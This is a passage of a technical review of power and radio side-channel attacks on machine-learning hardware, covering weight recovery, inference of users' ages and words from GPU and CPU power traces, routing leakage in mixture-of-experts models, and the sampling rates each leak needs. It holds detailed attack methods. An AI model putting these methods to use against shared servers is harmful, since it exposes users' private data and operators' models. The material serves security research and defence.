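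Quantisation, which stores weights in shorter formats, can also help or hinder the attacker. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, compared with about 35,000 in the range that BarraCUDA searched for 16-bit weights. Some quantisation methods also scale each block of weights so that the largest one takes the most extreme value available, so the attacker knows in advance that the block contains that value. But GPUs add up several products of these shorter weights in one instruction, so the attacker may have to guess several weights together.

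Fine-tuned models are a more realistic target. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, keeps a published model's weights fixed and trains small extra matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, a typical LoRA addition might have about 16,000 numbers, compared with about a million in the full matrix. An attacker who has the published model would need to recover only the added numbers, although nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a GPU from start to finish.

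### Weights from board-level power alone

No published study appears to have recovered the weights of a model running on a GPU from board-level power alone, whether measured through NVML or with a meter on the supply cable. In the GPU attacks that used NVIDIA's power readings, researchers identified model architectures, and Qaiss and colleagues doubt that such readings are detailed enough to recover weights.

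Weight recovery from power measurements has worked on simpler chips, such as FPGAs running at around 25 megahertz. Brosch and colleagues slowed their chip to 1 megahertz because, at higher speeds, the capacitors on the supply line mixed the power draw of neighbouring clock cycles. A data-centre GPU runs more than a thousand times faster than their slowed chip, and its regulators further smooth the variations in current before they reach the power cable.

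The closest result from a software power reading involves a CPU. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) reports that one attack used Intel's built-in energy counters to find which artificial neurons were active, then worked out all of a network's parameters from those patterns. The network was running inside SGX, Intel's technology for protecting a program from the rest of the machine. The result shows that an attacker doesn't always need to see individual multiplications, but not that the method would work on a GPU.

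NVML's refresh rate also limits weight recovery. Even if each new value revealed one complete weight, recovering a million weights at ten values a second would take about 28 hours, and a trillion would take about 3,200 years.

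## Recovering users' data

A user's prompt is harder to recover than a model's weights, mainly because the GPU may process the prompt only once. By contrast, BarraCUDA recorded up to 20 million traces while a GPU reused the same weights. CPA also relies on known inputs, but here the input is what the attacker is trying to recover. On a busy server, other users' requests add noise.

If the model is public, the attacker knows the weights and can in principle use CPA to recover numbers derived from the prompt. With a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, the GPU multiplies each of these numbers by 1,024 weights, so a single pass contains 1,024 products with the same secret factor. If a chip computed these products one at a time, the attacker could test guesses for the secret against 1,024 separate power readings. But a GPU computes many of them at once, along with products of other secrets, and a power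 meter records only the total.

An attacker who wants private information can succeed with much less than a full copy, because a single fact about a person, such as an illness, can do harm, whereas a single model weight is worthless by itself. In most attacks on users' data, the attacker therefore chooses among a limited set of possible answers instead of reconstructing every number.

### Profiling and repetition

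With profiling, the attacker does most of the measuring before the attack. They run the same model on known texts, record the power traces, and train a classifier to predict a text's contents from its trace. A single trace from the victim may then be enough. The classifier works only to the extent that the victim's text, hardware and software resemble those used in profiling, and it can predict only the kinds of content it was trained to recognise.

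The alternative is to make the server process the same private data many times. Language models already do this to some extent. The GPU rereads the keys and values in the KV cache for every new token, so it reads the prompt's about 500 times while generating a 500-token reply. A recurrent state also carries information from old messages into new computations. Someone who can send harmless requests to a stored conversation can therefore make the GPU use that conversation's private contents repeatedly.

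Fu and colleagues tested how long private information lasts in such a state, using Qwen3.5-2B, a small public language model. Each invented user had one of four private conditions. A classifier trained on the state early in the conversation still identified the condition 42% of the time after 24 further turns on public matters. In control conversations, where a different condition had replaced the original one, its answer matched the original only 21% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The classifier read the numbers in the state directly, so the test shows what information an attacker might find there but not whether power measurements would reveal it.

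### Estimating age from an A100's power

The A100 test combined profiling with repetition. The private texts came from SynthPAI, a public collection of 7,823 comments by 300 invented authors, each with a profile that lists an age. The model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, received an author's comments but not the profile, so any information about age had to come from the comments.

In the first version of the test, only the recurrent state came from the author's comments. The KV cache and other stored values came from a public text that was the same for everyone. The GPU then processed eight public tokens in a batch of 16 conversations, made up of the author's conversation and 15 copies of a public reference conversation. The copies all chose the same six experts at each step, so any additional group of multiplications came from the author's conversation:

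$$Z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{40}\sum_{t=1}^{8} \left|R_{\ell t} \setminus A_{\ell t}\right|$$

Here $R_{\ell t}$ is the set of experts the router picks for the author's conversation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $A_{\ell t}$ is the set it picks for the reference. The bars count the experts in $R_{\ell t}$ that are not in $A_{\ell t}$. If the reference uses experts 1 to 6 and the author's conversation uses 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12, the GPU runs eight groups instead of six, which adds two to $Z$. The measured totals of 209 to 465 correspond to 0.7 to 1.5 additional experts per layer and token.

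$Z$ acts as a distance between the author's conversation and the reference, and the attack uses four references, much as a navigator uses several landmarks:

1. Run other authors' comments through a copy of the model, record the experts it picks, and train a predictor that estimates age from the distances to the four references. Fu and colleagues used three-fifths of the authors, 180 people, for this.
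2. Have the GPU process the batch with the target's conversation, and find the moment when the power drops to idle.
3. Repeat this with a batch of references only, and subtract the two times.
4. Convert the time difference into a distance, using 24 authors whose distances are already known as a calibration.
5. Do the same for the other three references, and pass the four distances to the age predictor.

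To find the moment of the drop, the software tries every possible split of the readings into a busy part and an idle part, and keeps the split that minimises

$$\sum_{i \le k}\left(p_i-\bar{p}_{\text{busy}}\right)^2 + \sum_{i>k}\left(p_i-\bar{p}_{\text{idle}}\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th reading, $k$ is the last reading in the busy part, and each $\bar{p}$ is the average of its part. For five invented readings of 200, 210, 205, 60 and 62 watts, a split after the third gives 52, while a split after the second gives about 13,900. The method uses only the time of the drop, so a sensor that reads several per cent too high does little harm.

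Fu and colleagues then applied the attack to 60 authors who were not part of the profiling or calibration. The second version of the test, described below, used the same 60 authors. The table gives the average error in years.

| Source of the age estimate | Only the recurrent state is private | Ordinary stored session |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the median age | 11.33 | 11.33 |
| Power readings of the reference batches only | 11.35 | 11.02 |
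| Power readings of the target batches, with references subtracted | 7.78 | 9.64 |
| Exact distances, recorded inside the model | 7.56 | 8.32 |

In the first version, measuring distances through power added only 0.22 years of error compared with using exact distances. Most of the remaining error therefore arose because four distances contain little information about age, and a better power sensor would hardly have helped. The improvement over guessing the median was 3.56 years, with a 95% interval of 2.04 to 5.03. That interval reflects differences between authors but not variation from a new calibration or another card.

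### The more natural test

In the second version, a small service stored everything that normally remains after a model reads 256 tokens of text, including the KV cache. A single unprivileged account sent the public requests and read the power of the whole card, without seeing the private text or any reply. The improvement over guessing the median fell to 1.69 years, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0245. That is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the mechanism, because the rank correlation between the extra work in each batch and the delay in the power drop was 0.945.

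The service had also given this account a handle that let it add tokens to each stored conversation without reading it. Few real services would let an ordinary tenant add to another's conversation, though an operator or a shared agent platform might have this kind of access without being allowed to see the contents. If the service also returned the replies, the attacker could simply ask the model about the user.

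The attack took eight recordings per author, one with the target and one without it for each of the four references. Each recording had a 40-second slot, for a total of 320 seconds per author. Calibrating on 24 authors took another 2.1 hours. During each recording in the first version, the GPU processed the public tokens on 28 copies of the stored conversation so that every repetition started from the same state. It therefore used each author's private state 112 times.

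Conditions on a commercial server would be less favourable to the attacker, who would need the server to batch the victim's conversation with 15 copies of a chosen reference. Fu and colleagues removed the neighbouring MIG instance before the first version and reserved memory to keep other jobs out of the victim's instance. They give no accuracy figure for a card with a busy neighbour, whose changes in power draw would appear in the same parent GPU power reading. The recordings for both age results also came from ordinary accounts on the host, not from a tenant's container.

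The signal also depends on the software. Granite's published code runs each expert that receives a token as a separate group of multiplications, which is why a different expert takes additional time. A server that handled the experts differently might leak less, or at a different point in the trace. The result is good evidence that private text can change a data-centre GPU's power draw in a way that someone with an ordinary account can use, but much weaker evidence that one customer of a real service could learn another customer's age.

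### Reading a secret state on a test board

The age estimates relied on activity leakage. To test whether values alone could give away a private fact, Fu and colleagues needed a calculation with exactly the same steps for everyone. They took it from Qwen3.5-2B, where part of the recurrent state is a 128 × 128 table of numbers. Reading one column of the table means computing

$$o_r = \sum_{i=1}^{128} c_i\,S_{i,r}$$

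where $S$ is the secret state, $r$ is the column, and the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the token that the model is processing. This has the same form as multiplying a matrix of weights by an input, except that the table holds a user's history.

They ran this calculation on a CW305, a board for studying leaks from chips. They programmed its FPGA with a single multiplier and ran it at 10 megahertz. A sampler took 40 million readings a second, or four per clock cycle. The instructions, memory addresses and order of operations were the same for every person, so the schedule revealed nothing about any of them.

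Each invented user had two secrets, a private condition and a "vault word", each with four possible values. The researchers profiled 512 users and tested on 64 new ones. In the first experiment, both the state and the coefficients came from the user's own conversation. In the second, everyone had the same coefficients, and only the state differed. For the control, the chip performed the same multiplications on public numbers instead of the secret state. The table gives the number of users, out of 64, whose secret the classifier identified.

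| Secret | Guessing | Own coefficients: real state | Own coefficients: control | Same coefficients: real state | Same coefficients: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 16 | 51 | 11 | 51 | 18 |
| Vault word | 16 | 49 | 25 | 42 | 15 |
| Both | 4 | 40 | 5 | 34 | 5 |

The second experiment shows operand leakage more clearly. In the first, the coefficients also depended on the private conversation, and the secret state could still reach an input register during the control, which may be why the control identified 25 vault words, well above chance. In the second, the coefficients were identical and only public data entered the chip during the control. The control then did about as well as guessing, while the real state still revealed the condition of 51 users. Since the steps were identical, the difference in power must have come from the values.

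Those figures come from a classifier that subtracted the control trace from the real one, which an attacker usually could not do. With only the real traces, it still identified the condition for 49 users and the vault word for 42 in the second experiment. But repetition helped a great deal. In each of four test blocks, the chip ran every group of eight multiplications 1,600 times. Measurements for the second experiment took about 21 seconds per user, including the controls.

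The experiment shows that a fixed schedule is not enough to protect private data, which applies to GPUs in principle too. It does not show that the same secrets would leak from a GPU's power readings. The FPGA did one multiplication at a time, and the researchers rounded the state to 8 bits. One layer of the model has 16 such tables, so reading them all takes about 262,000 multiplications, which a GPU would spread across many units running at once. As with weights, the GPU's faster clock and its regulators would blur the signal further. Nobody knows how close to the chip an attacker would have to measure for this to matter on a GPU.

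### Words from a Raspberry Pi's radio emissions

The most detailed recovery of text from a physical signal so far comes from a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU and left attacks on GPUs to future work. They measured radio emissions rather than power, using a small magnetic probe on the underside of the circuit board, directly opposite the processor.

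They targeted the last step in generating a token. The model has by then summarised the conversation in a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. To choose the next token, it multiplies this state by a matrix with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is the matrix, and $z$ contains a score for each token. Computing $z$ requires about 263 million multiplications, which took about 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi with the processor fixed at 1.5 gigahertz. The oscilloscope took 11.25 million readings in that time, or 500 million a second.

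The matrix is public and the same for every token, so differences between recordings come from the hidden state, which depends on the conversation. An H100 at peak speed would do the same number of multiplications in about half a microsecond, although fetching the matrix from memory would take longer. The slow CPU gave the researchers a long, regular signal, which would be very short on a data-centre GPU.

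The researchers made 120,750 recordings of the model generating 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They turned each recording into a spectrogram, an image of which frequencies are strong at which moments, and trained an image-recognition network on the spectrograms. On new recordings of the same words, the network identified the correct word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Networks given the raw readings were right only 5% to 7% of the time, so how an attacker processes a recording can matter as much as how they make it.

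A classifier with 50 options can recognise only those 50 words. To score the whole vocabulary, the researchers trained a second network to estimate the hidden state and multiplied the estimate by the public matrix. This needed more recordings for each word.

| Recordings per word in training | Correct among 50 words | Correct among all 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
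| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The last column covers only the 50 profiled words. For 25 words not used to train the network, an improved version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of recordings, with a median rank of 54, but never in the top five. The attacker would learn the general subject more often than the exact word. An earlier version's guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

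Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to recover the prompt, because the hidden state depends on everything the model has read. They generated 2.7 million pairs of prompts and hidden states in software and trained a language model to turn a state back into text. When given states estimated from the radio signal, this model produced text with an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 to the real prompt, where 1 is identical. The exact keyword appeared in 88.7% of cases.

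Every prompt in that test asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word and nothing else. The attack therefore had to recover one instruction and one changing word, and a guess with the right instruction but the wrong word would still have been fairly similar to the original. Real prompts vary far more. The recovery model had not seen this wording in training, so the result is more than memorisation, but it is no evidence that the attack could recover a typical paragraph.

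The recordings were also made under unusually controlled conditions. The keyword was always the second token of the reply, the clock speed was fixed, and an electrical signal from the board marked when the calculation started. An attacker would have to find that moment from the recording alone and cope with changing clock speeds. The researchers consider both problems solvable. Within these limits, and after extensive profiling, the network identified each word from a single recording.

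### What expert choices reveal about text

Granite's router revealed something about an author's age, but routing choices contain much more information than that attack could use. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much, and distinguished two records of a model's routing. The expert load is the number of prompt tokens each expert receives during prefill. The expert sequence is the set of experts that handles each new token during decode.

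In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each of 26 layers uses six of its 64 experts for every token. That allows about 75 million combinations per layer, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary, so the combination used for a token can almost identify it. To test this, Ding and colleagues instrumented the model's code to record the exact expert sequences and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier recovered more than 90% of the tokens in the model's replies when the training and test replies came from the same dataset. When trained on one subject and tested on another, it recovered between 68% and 86%.

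To test whether prompts could be recovered, they tried to identify which of 116 illnesses an invented patient had. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time. The table gives the accuracy with exact expert loads, so it shows how much the routing reveals without measurement error.

| Model | Experts per layer | Prompt from a known template | Prompt from a new template | Short free text | Long free text |
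|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 99.9% | 95.4% | 56.5% | 68.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 100% | 96.8% | 74.4% | 94.5% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 47.3% | 16.6% | 9.5% | 8.2% |

Knowing the prompt template helps an attacker because only a few words change between prompts. Models with many specialised experts leak more than TinyMixtral, which has four large ones. Prompts on related subjects are harder to tell apart. In a model with 1,664 experts, the load on 353 of them differed significantly between prompts about a cold and prompts about haemophilia, compared with 85 for prompts about two types of cancer.

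The researchers then obtained these records from an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, without measuring power or changing the victim's code. To find the expert load, they used Nsight, NVIDIA's performance analysis tool, to count each expert's threads. This count rose exactly in step with the number of tokens. The attack identified the illness in 99.8% of short prompts that followed a known template.

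To recover the expert sequence, the attack used the TLB, a small store of recently used memory addresses. The attacker fills it with other addresses, lets the model generate one token, and then times a read from each expert's memory. A fast read suggests that the model has just used that expert. This method recovered 82.5% of the reply's tokens, compared with 93.6% from exact records of the expert sequence. It required the attacker and the victim to share the model's memory, and the attacker had to stay synchronized with the model at every token.

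A power meter reveals much less than either method. It records one total for the whole card, while the expert load in DeepSeek-V2-Lite consists of 1,664 numbers. The attack on the A100 compressed all the routing for eight tokens into one delay per reference. A faster meter might do better, because the published DeepSeek code runs its experts one after another, and each takes longer when it has more tokens. On a CPU, Ding and colleagues estimated the loads by measuring these durations through the processor's caches. If a power trace showed where one expert ended and the next began, an attacker could try the same on a GPU. No study has reported this attack, and in a shared batch every user's tokens would contribute to the same durations.

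### Prompts and replies from GPU power

No published study appears to have used the power draw of a data-centre GPU to recover the wording of a prompt or reply, or to identify the topic of a conversation. Consistent with this, the overview of earlier attacks in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) describes the use of software readings such as NVIDIA's to recover model architectures, layer types and settings. The study itself uses power traces from small embedded devices to infer whether a record was part of a model's training data.

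Most attacks that recover text from shared computers work by finding out which parts of memory a model uses. *I Know What You Said* (2025) uses the CPU's cache to find the position in a table where the model looks up each token, which identifies the token. The method still works when a GPU handles the later layers, as long as the CPU does the lookup. It recovers a prompt's tokens in scrambled order because the model looks them up together.

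*SLAC* (2026) applies a similar idea to Apple chips, whose CPU and GPU share a cache. It targets sensitive keywords in prompts, such as diseases and stock tickers. For replies, it narrows each token to a set of candidates and uses a local copy of the model to pick the most likely one. *SparLeak* (2026) exploits models that read only part of their KV cache for each token, since which part they read depends on the text. Total power does not identify a memory address, so we can infer little from these results about what a power meter could recover.

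The lengths of prompts and responses are a more realistic target. *PAGE404* estimated lengths from memory-management delays, in a test with 20 prompts on a small Google model. On a GPU doing little other work, an attacker should be able to make the same estimate from how long prefill and decode last in a power trace.

Recovering actual text takes far more information than estimating length or age. The better of the two age results gives about half a bit of information per person, if the errors keep the same general shape (log₂(11.33/7.78) ≈ 0.54). Identifying one token among 128,256 takes about 17 bits if all are equally likely. The figure is considerably lower for ordinary text, because a language model can predict much of it, but names, diagnoses and passwords are the hardest parts to predict. Running the A100 attack for longer would not recover the text, because it measures the same four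 distances each time. An attacker would need a signal that changes with each token and a way to separate it from everything else on the card.

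## What sampling rate each kind of leak needs

Operators use power readings to run their GPUs and plan their electricity supply, so few would want to give them up. They could publish the readings less often instead, but sampling too slowly to capture a particular event doesn't guarantee safety. The event's length gives a clear sampling rate for detecting it, but attackers can often make the event last longer or learn what they want without seeing it.

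### Seeing an event once

To resolve an event that lasts $T$ seconds in a single recording, a sensor needs at least

$$f = \frac{2}{T}$$

readings a second. Suppose the sensor divides time into equal slots and reports the average power in each. If a slot is half as long as the event, at least one slot falls entirely inside the event, wherever the event starts, and its reading covers nothing else. With longer slots, every reading may mix the event with whatever came before or after it.

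The table applies the formula to four events and compares the results with the A100's built-in sensor, which updates about ten times a second. The layer's duration is based on an assumed 80-layer model that takes 20 milliseconds to generate a token.

| Event | Length | Readings needed per second | Compared with the A100's sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating one token | 20 ms | 100 | 10 times faster |
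| One layer | 0.25 ms | 8,000 | 800 times faster |
| A short kernel | 10 µs | 200,000 | 20,000 times faster |
| One clock cycle at 1.5 GHz | 0.67 ns | 3 billion | 300 million times faster |

By this measure, the A100's power sensor can't resolve events shorter than 200 milliseconds. An open-source meter on the power cable that records 20,000 sets of readings a second could distinguish individual layers but not short kernels.

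Real attacks have sampled both faster and slower than the formula gives. On the Jetson Nano, BarraCUDA needed at least five readings per clock cycle to detect any leakage, and Horvath and colleagues took about 22 per cycle when they attacked tensor cores. The attack on the Raspberry Pi identified words with only one reading every three clock cycles, because its classifier used the whole 22.5-millisecond calculation instead of single cycles.

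### Repetition turns a short difference into a long one

If a secret makes a piece of work last $d$ seconds longer, and the GPU repeats that work $n$ times in a row, the delays add up to $nd$. The sampling rate needed then falls to

$$f = \frac{2}{nd}$$

In a test of the A100 attack on 32 authors, Fu and colleagues had the model process eight public tokens on each of 32 copies of a stored conversation. The private conversation delayed the drop to idle by an average of 1.0869 seconds, or 34 milliseconds per copy and 4.2 milliseconds per token. Each copy's delay came from 209 to 465 extra groups of expert multiplications, so each group added roughly a tenth of a millisecond.

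| Work covered | Delay | Readings needed per second |
|---|---|---|
| One extra group of multiplications | About 0.1 ms | About 20,000 |
| One token | 4.2 ms | About 470 |
| One copy of the conversation (8 tokens) | 34 ms | About 60 |
| All 32 copies | 1.09 s | About 2 |

Fu and colleagues polled the sensor 50 times a second, which was too slow to resolve the delay from a single copy. The sensor itself probably refreshed only ten times a second. Either rate was more than enough when one recording contained all 32 copies.

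Faster sampling would probably not have helped much. In the same test, estimates of how long the GPU worked, based on the drop in power, were off by an average of 0.31 seconds. That is about three times the sensor's refresh interval, so something other than the sampling rate probably caused most of the error. The error was also about nine times the delay from one copy. If it stays the same however long the work lasts, the attacker needs at least ten copies before the delay exceeds the error.

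Repeating the work within one recording is also much more efficient than averaging separate recordings. Running 32 copies in a row makes the delay 32 times as large while the timing error stays the same. Averaging 32 recordings of one copy each reduces the error only by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, so matching the single long recording would take 32², or 1,024, short ones.

The attack might therefore still work with a much slower sensor. With one reading a second, the drop to idle could happen anywhere between two readings, which adds an average error of about 0.25 seconds if the attacker guesses the midpoint. That is slightly less than the error Fu and colleagues already had, and doubling the number of copies would double the delay. Nobody has published a test of the attack at this rate, but based on these figures there is no reason to think that one reading a second is safe.

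Repetition also helps when a secret changes how much power a calculation draws rather than how long it takes. A slow reading that covers thousands of identical calculations gives their average power, including whatever the secret adds to each. The PLATYPUS attack, which Fu and colleagues cite, recovered keys for the AES cipher from power readings of a whole processor, each covering many encryptions. Linux restricted access to the readings after the PLATYPUS researchers disclosed the attack.

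An attacker may even be able to force the repetition. AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that makes AMD processors speculatively replay parts of the victim's code. The replays amplify the leak and reduce the noise in low-resolution power readings enough to extract bytes of an AES key. The victim was a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP or its predecessor, SEV-ES. AMD regards the attack as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. The attack is evidence that a slow sensor can leak a key even with confidential computing on, though the evidence is from CPUs, not GPUs.

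To repeat a measurement, the attacker needs some way to make the GPU use the same secret again. An attacker who can only watch a stranger's requests has to rely on the repetition that the server does anyway.

### Average levels don't need fast readings

Some information leaks through the average power level, which even a very slow sensor can measure. Averaging over a window weakens fast fluctuations but preserves a steady difference. If one model draws 200 watts for a minute and another draws 210, the 10-watt gap is the same whether the sensor reports once a second or a thousand times a second.

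Chaudhuri and colleagues identified model families from about seven readings a second. They had hoped to sample 10 or 100 times a second, but a single run of their small test model was too short to show a clear pattern. They then tried to sample once a second to get a longer trace, but could not go below seven. Slower sampling does not make a run last longer, however. The main experiment probably worked because each model ran continuously for 120 seconds. Averaging the resulting 840 readings reduces random noise about 29-fold if the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

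Temperature changes even more slowly than power, but it also carried information in their tests. The A40 warmed gradually over those 120 seconds, at a rate that depended on the size of the model.

One reading a second can be enough to tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports 98.15% accuracy from five seconds of readings and 98.21% from 30 seconds, though power was only one of the nine signals it used.

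Experiments with much faster probes suggest the same thing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp downsampled their recordings of the H200 and retrained the classifier at each rate. Accuracy was 96.6% at 9.8 million readings a second, 92.1% at 76,000 and 94.6% at 38,000, so the differences between rates may be little more than random variation. Kimpson, who recorded the same GPU model, reports that 99.3% of the variance in a training trace lay below 20 kilohertz, which helps explain why the lower rates worked nearly as well.

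Frequencies above 20 kilohertz could still be useful to an attacker. A feature that accounts for most of the variance helps in recognising training, but a secret value might affect only the remaining 0.7%. The thinned recordings also do not show how well a power sensor would do at ten readings a second, because the probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 hertz and does not measure a steady level.

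### When speed does help

Faster sampling helps most when an event is short and rare, and the observer can't make it happen again. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one such case, a way of disguising training that they call diluted LoRA. The operator fine-tunes only small extra matrices and hides the updates among long stretches of inference, so an update fills about 1% of a five-second recording, or 50 milliseconds.

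By the formula, resolving an update of that length requires 40 readings a second. A sensor like the H100's, which measures for 25 milliseconds out of every 100, would miss a quarter of such updates completely. Gargiulo and Kulp used a 20-millisecond moving average to look for the brief dip in current during each update. This raised the detection rate of their classifier, which had not been trained on this disguise, from between 48% and 88% to at least 98%.

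The classifier that used one reading a second detected only about 43% of the hardest disguised training in its tests, which was also a diluted form of LoRA. The two studies used different models, GPUs and versions of the disguise, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of sampling rate. It is consistent with the arithmetic, though, because a slow sensor often takes no reading during the update.

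Even a perfect meter cannot always show how much work a GPU is doing, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage. For example, a GPU draws 200 watts for its arithmetic whether it performs 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an inspector with a noise-free power meter could fail to rule out. They measured how much the energy needed for computation varies on A100s and assumed the operator would exploit that variation as far as possible. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity in the declared number format over the same period. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule they designed to match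 the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

If the inspector could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the bound fell to 0.059 in the most restricted case. Kimpson and colleagues got this improvement from extra information, not faster sampling. Their calculation uses only the total energy, so it ignores clues in the shape of the trace, such as the dip during an update. It also assumes the operator is trying to deceive the inspector, whereas a cloud customer with an ordinary workload is not.

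### What a slow sensor can't carry

A low sampling rate protects some secrets, because each reading holds a limited amount of information. If readings from a 400-watt GPU are reliable to the nearest watt, each can take about 400 values, or 8.6 bits. Ten readings a second then carry at most 86 bits a second.

A server that generates a token every 20 milliseconds produces 50 tokens a second. If all 128,256 possible tokens were equally likely, each would contain about 17 bits, and the reply would contain 850 bits a second. Ordinary text is more predictable, but the attacker would still need each token to contain less than 1.7 bits. In practice the limit is lower, because noise and other users' work also affect the readings.

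The A100 and H100 sensors also measure power for only a quarter of the time, which covers little more than one of the five tokens generated in each 100 milliseconds. The other tokens have almost no effect on the reading. An attacker who monitors a single generation of a reply through NVML therefore can't reconstruct its wording, however good the classifier.

The limit doesn't apply to a single fact, such as which of four conditions a patient has, because that takes only two bits. It also protects a prompt less well than a reply, because the GPU may use the prompt's stored keys and values hundreds of times, giving the sensor many chances to measure their effect.

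### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments in order of sampling rate. For experiments that used NVML, it gives the polling rate, but the sensor may have refreshed more slowly. A power meter sampling at the same rate might not have worked in the experiments that used radio emissions.

| Study | What it identified or recovered | Readings per second | Instrument and access | Recordings | Device | Confidential computing |
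|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or other work | 1 | Nine NVML signals; software on the host | 1,404 runs | Nine types of NVIDIA GPU | Not reported |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Model family and size, from a known list | 7 | nvidia-smi; ordinary account | 100 of 120 seconds per model | A40 | Not supported |
| Fu and colleagues | A user's approximate age | 50 (about 10 new values) | NVML; ordinary account on the host | 320 seconds per person | A100 | Not reported |
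| Arefin and Serwadda | Model family, from a known list | 40,000 | Current sensor in an HDMI or USB port | Labelled recordings of ten families | RTX 2060 Super | Not supported |
| Kimpson | Undeclared work | 199,808 | Rogowski coil; open server | 23.4 hours | H200 | Not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues | Layers and their settings | 8 million | Radio antenna up to five metres away | 141,000 runs | Five consumer GPUs | Not supported |
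| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or other work | 10 million | Rogowski coil; open server | 1,610 of five seconds | H200 | Not reported |
| Fu and colleagues | A private fact in a model's state | 40 million | Power supply of a test board | 6,400 per person, including controls | FPGA at 10 MHz | Not applicable |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | A word in a reply | 500 million | Magnetic probe under the board | 120,750 in all; one to identify a word | Raspberry Pi 5 (CPU) | Not applicable |
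| BarraCUDA | Model weights | 10 billion | Radio probe beside the chip | Up to 20 million | Jetson Nano | Not applicable |
| Horvath and colleagues | Model weights | 20 billion | Radio probe at the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Jetson Orin Nano | Not applicable |

None of the GPU experiments is reported to have had confidential computing switched on. Only the H200 and some of the GPUs in the first row are from generations that fully support it, so most of the experiments could not have tested it.

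Every experiment in the table that took up to 10 million readings a second relied mainly on differences in activity, such as the size of the model or the amount of expert work. The attacks in the bottom four rows exploited the values being processed. They used at least 40 million readings a second, on devices that compute far less in parallel than a data-centre GPU.

### Four bands of sampling rates

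At a few readings a second, an observer can tell when a GPU is busy and, with profiling, which of several known models it is running. Nobody has published an experiment that recovers users' data at this rate. The NVML study of hidden training calls its readings privacy-preserving because they involve no access to weights, training data or code. That is true of the readings themselves, but one of the study's nine signals is power, and Fu and colleagues used power alone to estimate users' ages. They polled faster, but the earlier calculation suggests that more repetition could make up for a slower rate.

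The only published case of personal information recovered from a data-centre GPU's power draw is at the bottom of the range from tens to hundreds of readings a second, because the A100's sensor refreshed only about ten times a second. At 100 readings a second, a meter on the power cable might in principle count the tokens in a reply one by one on a quiet server. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 hertz, so a few hundred readings a second should be enough to tell them apart. Attacks on users' data at these higher rates are untested, partly because NVIDIA's built-in sensors are too slow and outside probes usually sample much faster.

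Researchers taking between one thousand and one million power readings a second have told training from inference, flagged undeclared work and recognised model families. Individual layers should start to become distinguishable at these rates if they differ enough in power and the voltage regulators let the changes through. None of the GPU experiments described here has recovered weights or a user's data with a power meter at these rates.

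Sampling a GPU's supply cable faster may reveal little more. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised types of work with practically the same accuracy at 305,000 readings a second as at 9.8 million, but their result covers only that task. Sampling at millions to billions of readings a second has revealed individual values when the probe was close to the chip and the chip was small or slow. Nobody has published such a measurement beside the chip of an A100, H100 or newer data-centre GPU, so it is unknown whether an attacker could see individual values there or how many recordings that would take.

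### Does data leakage begin at a kilohertz?

No published study appears to claim that kilohertz sampling makes data leakage practical, and the experiments give that claim little support. The event-length formula does make a threshold of about a kilohertz look plausible, since single layers of a large model become visible at several thousand readings a second.

On the A100, someone polling power 50 times a second could roughly estimate a person's age, so data can leak even at sampling rates below a kilohertz. That attack is also easier to carry out, because it needed only an ordinary account on the host, whereas a kilohertz measurement usually requires a probe on an open server or a device in one of its ports.

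There is also no evidence that sampling at a kilohertz is enough to recover individual values. Experiments in the kilohertz range identified workloads and models, while those that recovered individual values sampled at 40 MHz or more.

Kilohertz sampling could still make the A100 attack much stronger. A meter that could time each of the 40 layers for each of the eight tokens would give up to 320 measurements per pass instead of a single delay, so the attack might need far less repetition. Detecting one extra group of multiplications, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond, would require about 20,000 readings a second. Changes that fast are close to the limit of what a GPU's regulators pass on to the supply cable, and other work on the card would add noise. Nobody has published such a test.

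## Why confidential computing leaves the power channel open

No one appears to have published an attack that recovers a model or a user's data from the power draw of a GPU in CC-On mode, or of AMD's or Google's AI accelerators in a protected environment. That is weak evidence of safety, because few people have looked. According to the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), researchers have not systematically studied how attention or the KV cache leaks information from inside such environments. The case that the power channel stays open is therefore based on how NVIDIA's protections work and on attacks against protected CPUs.

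### What NVIDIA promises

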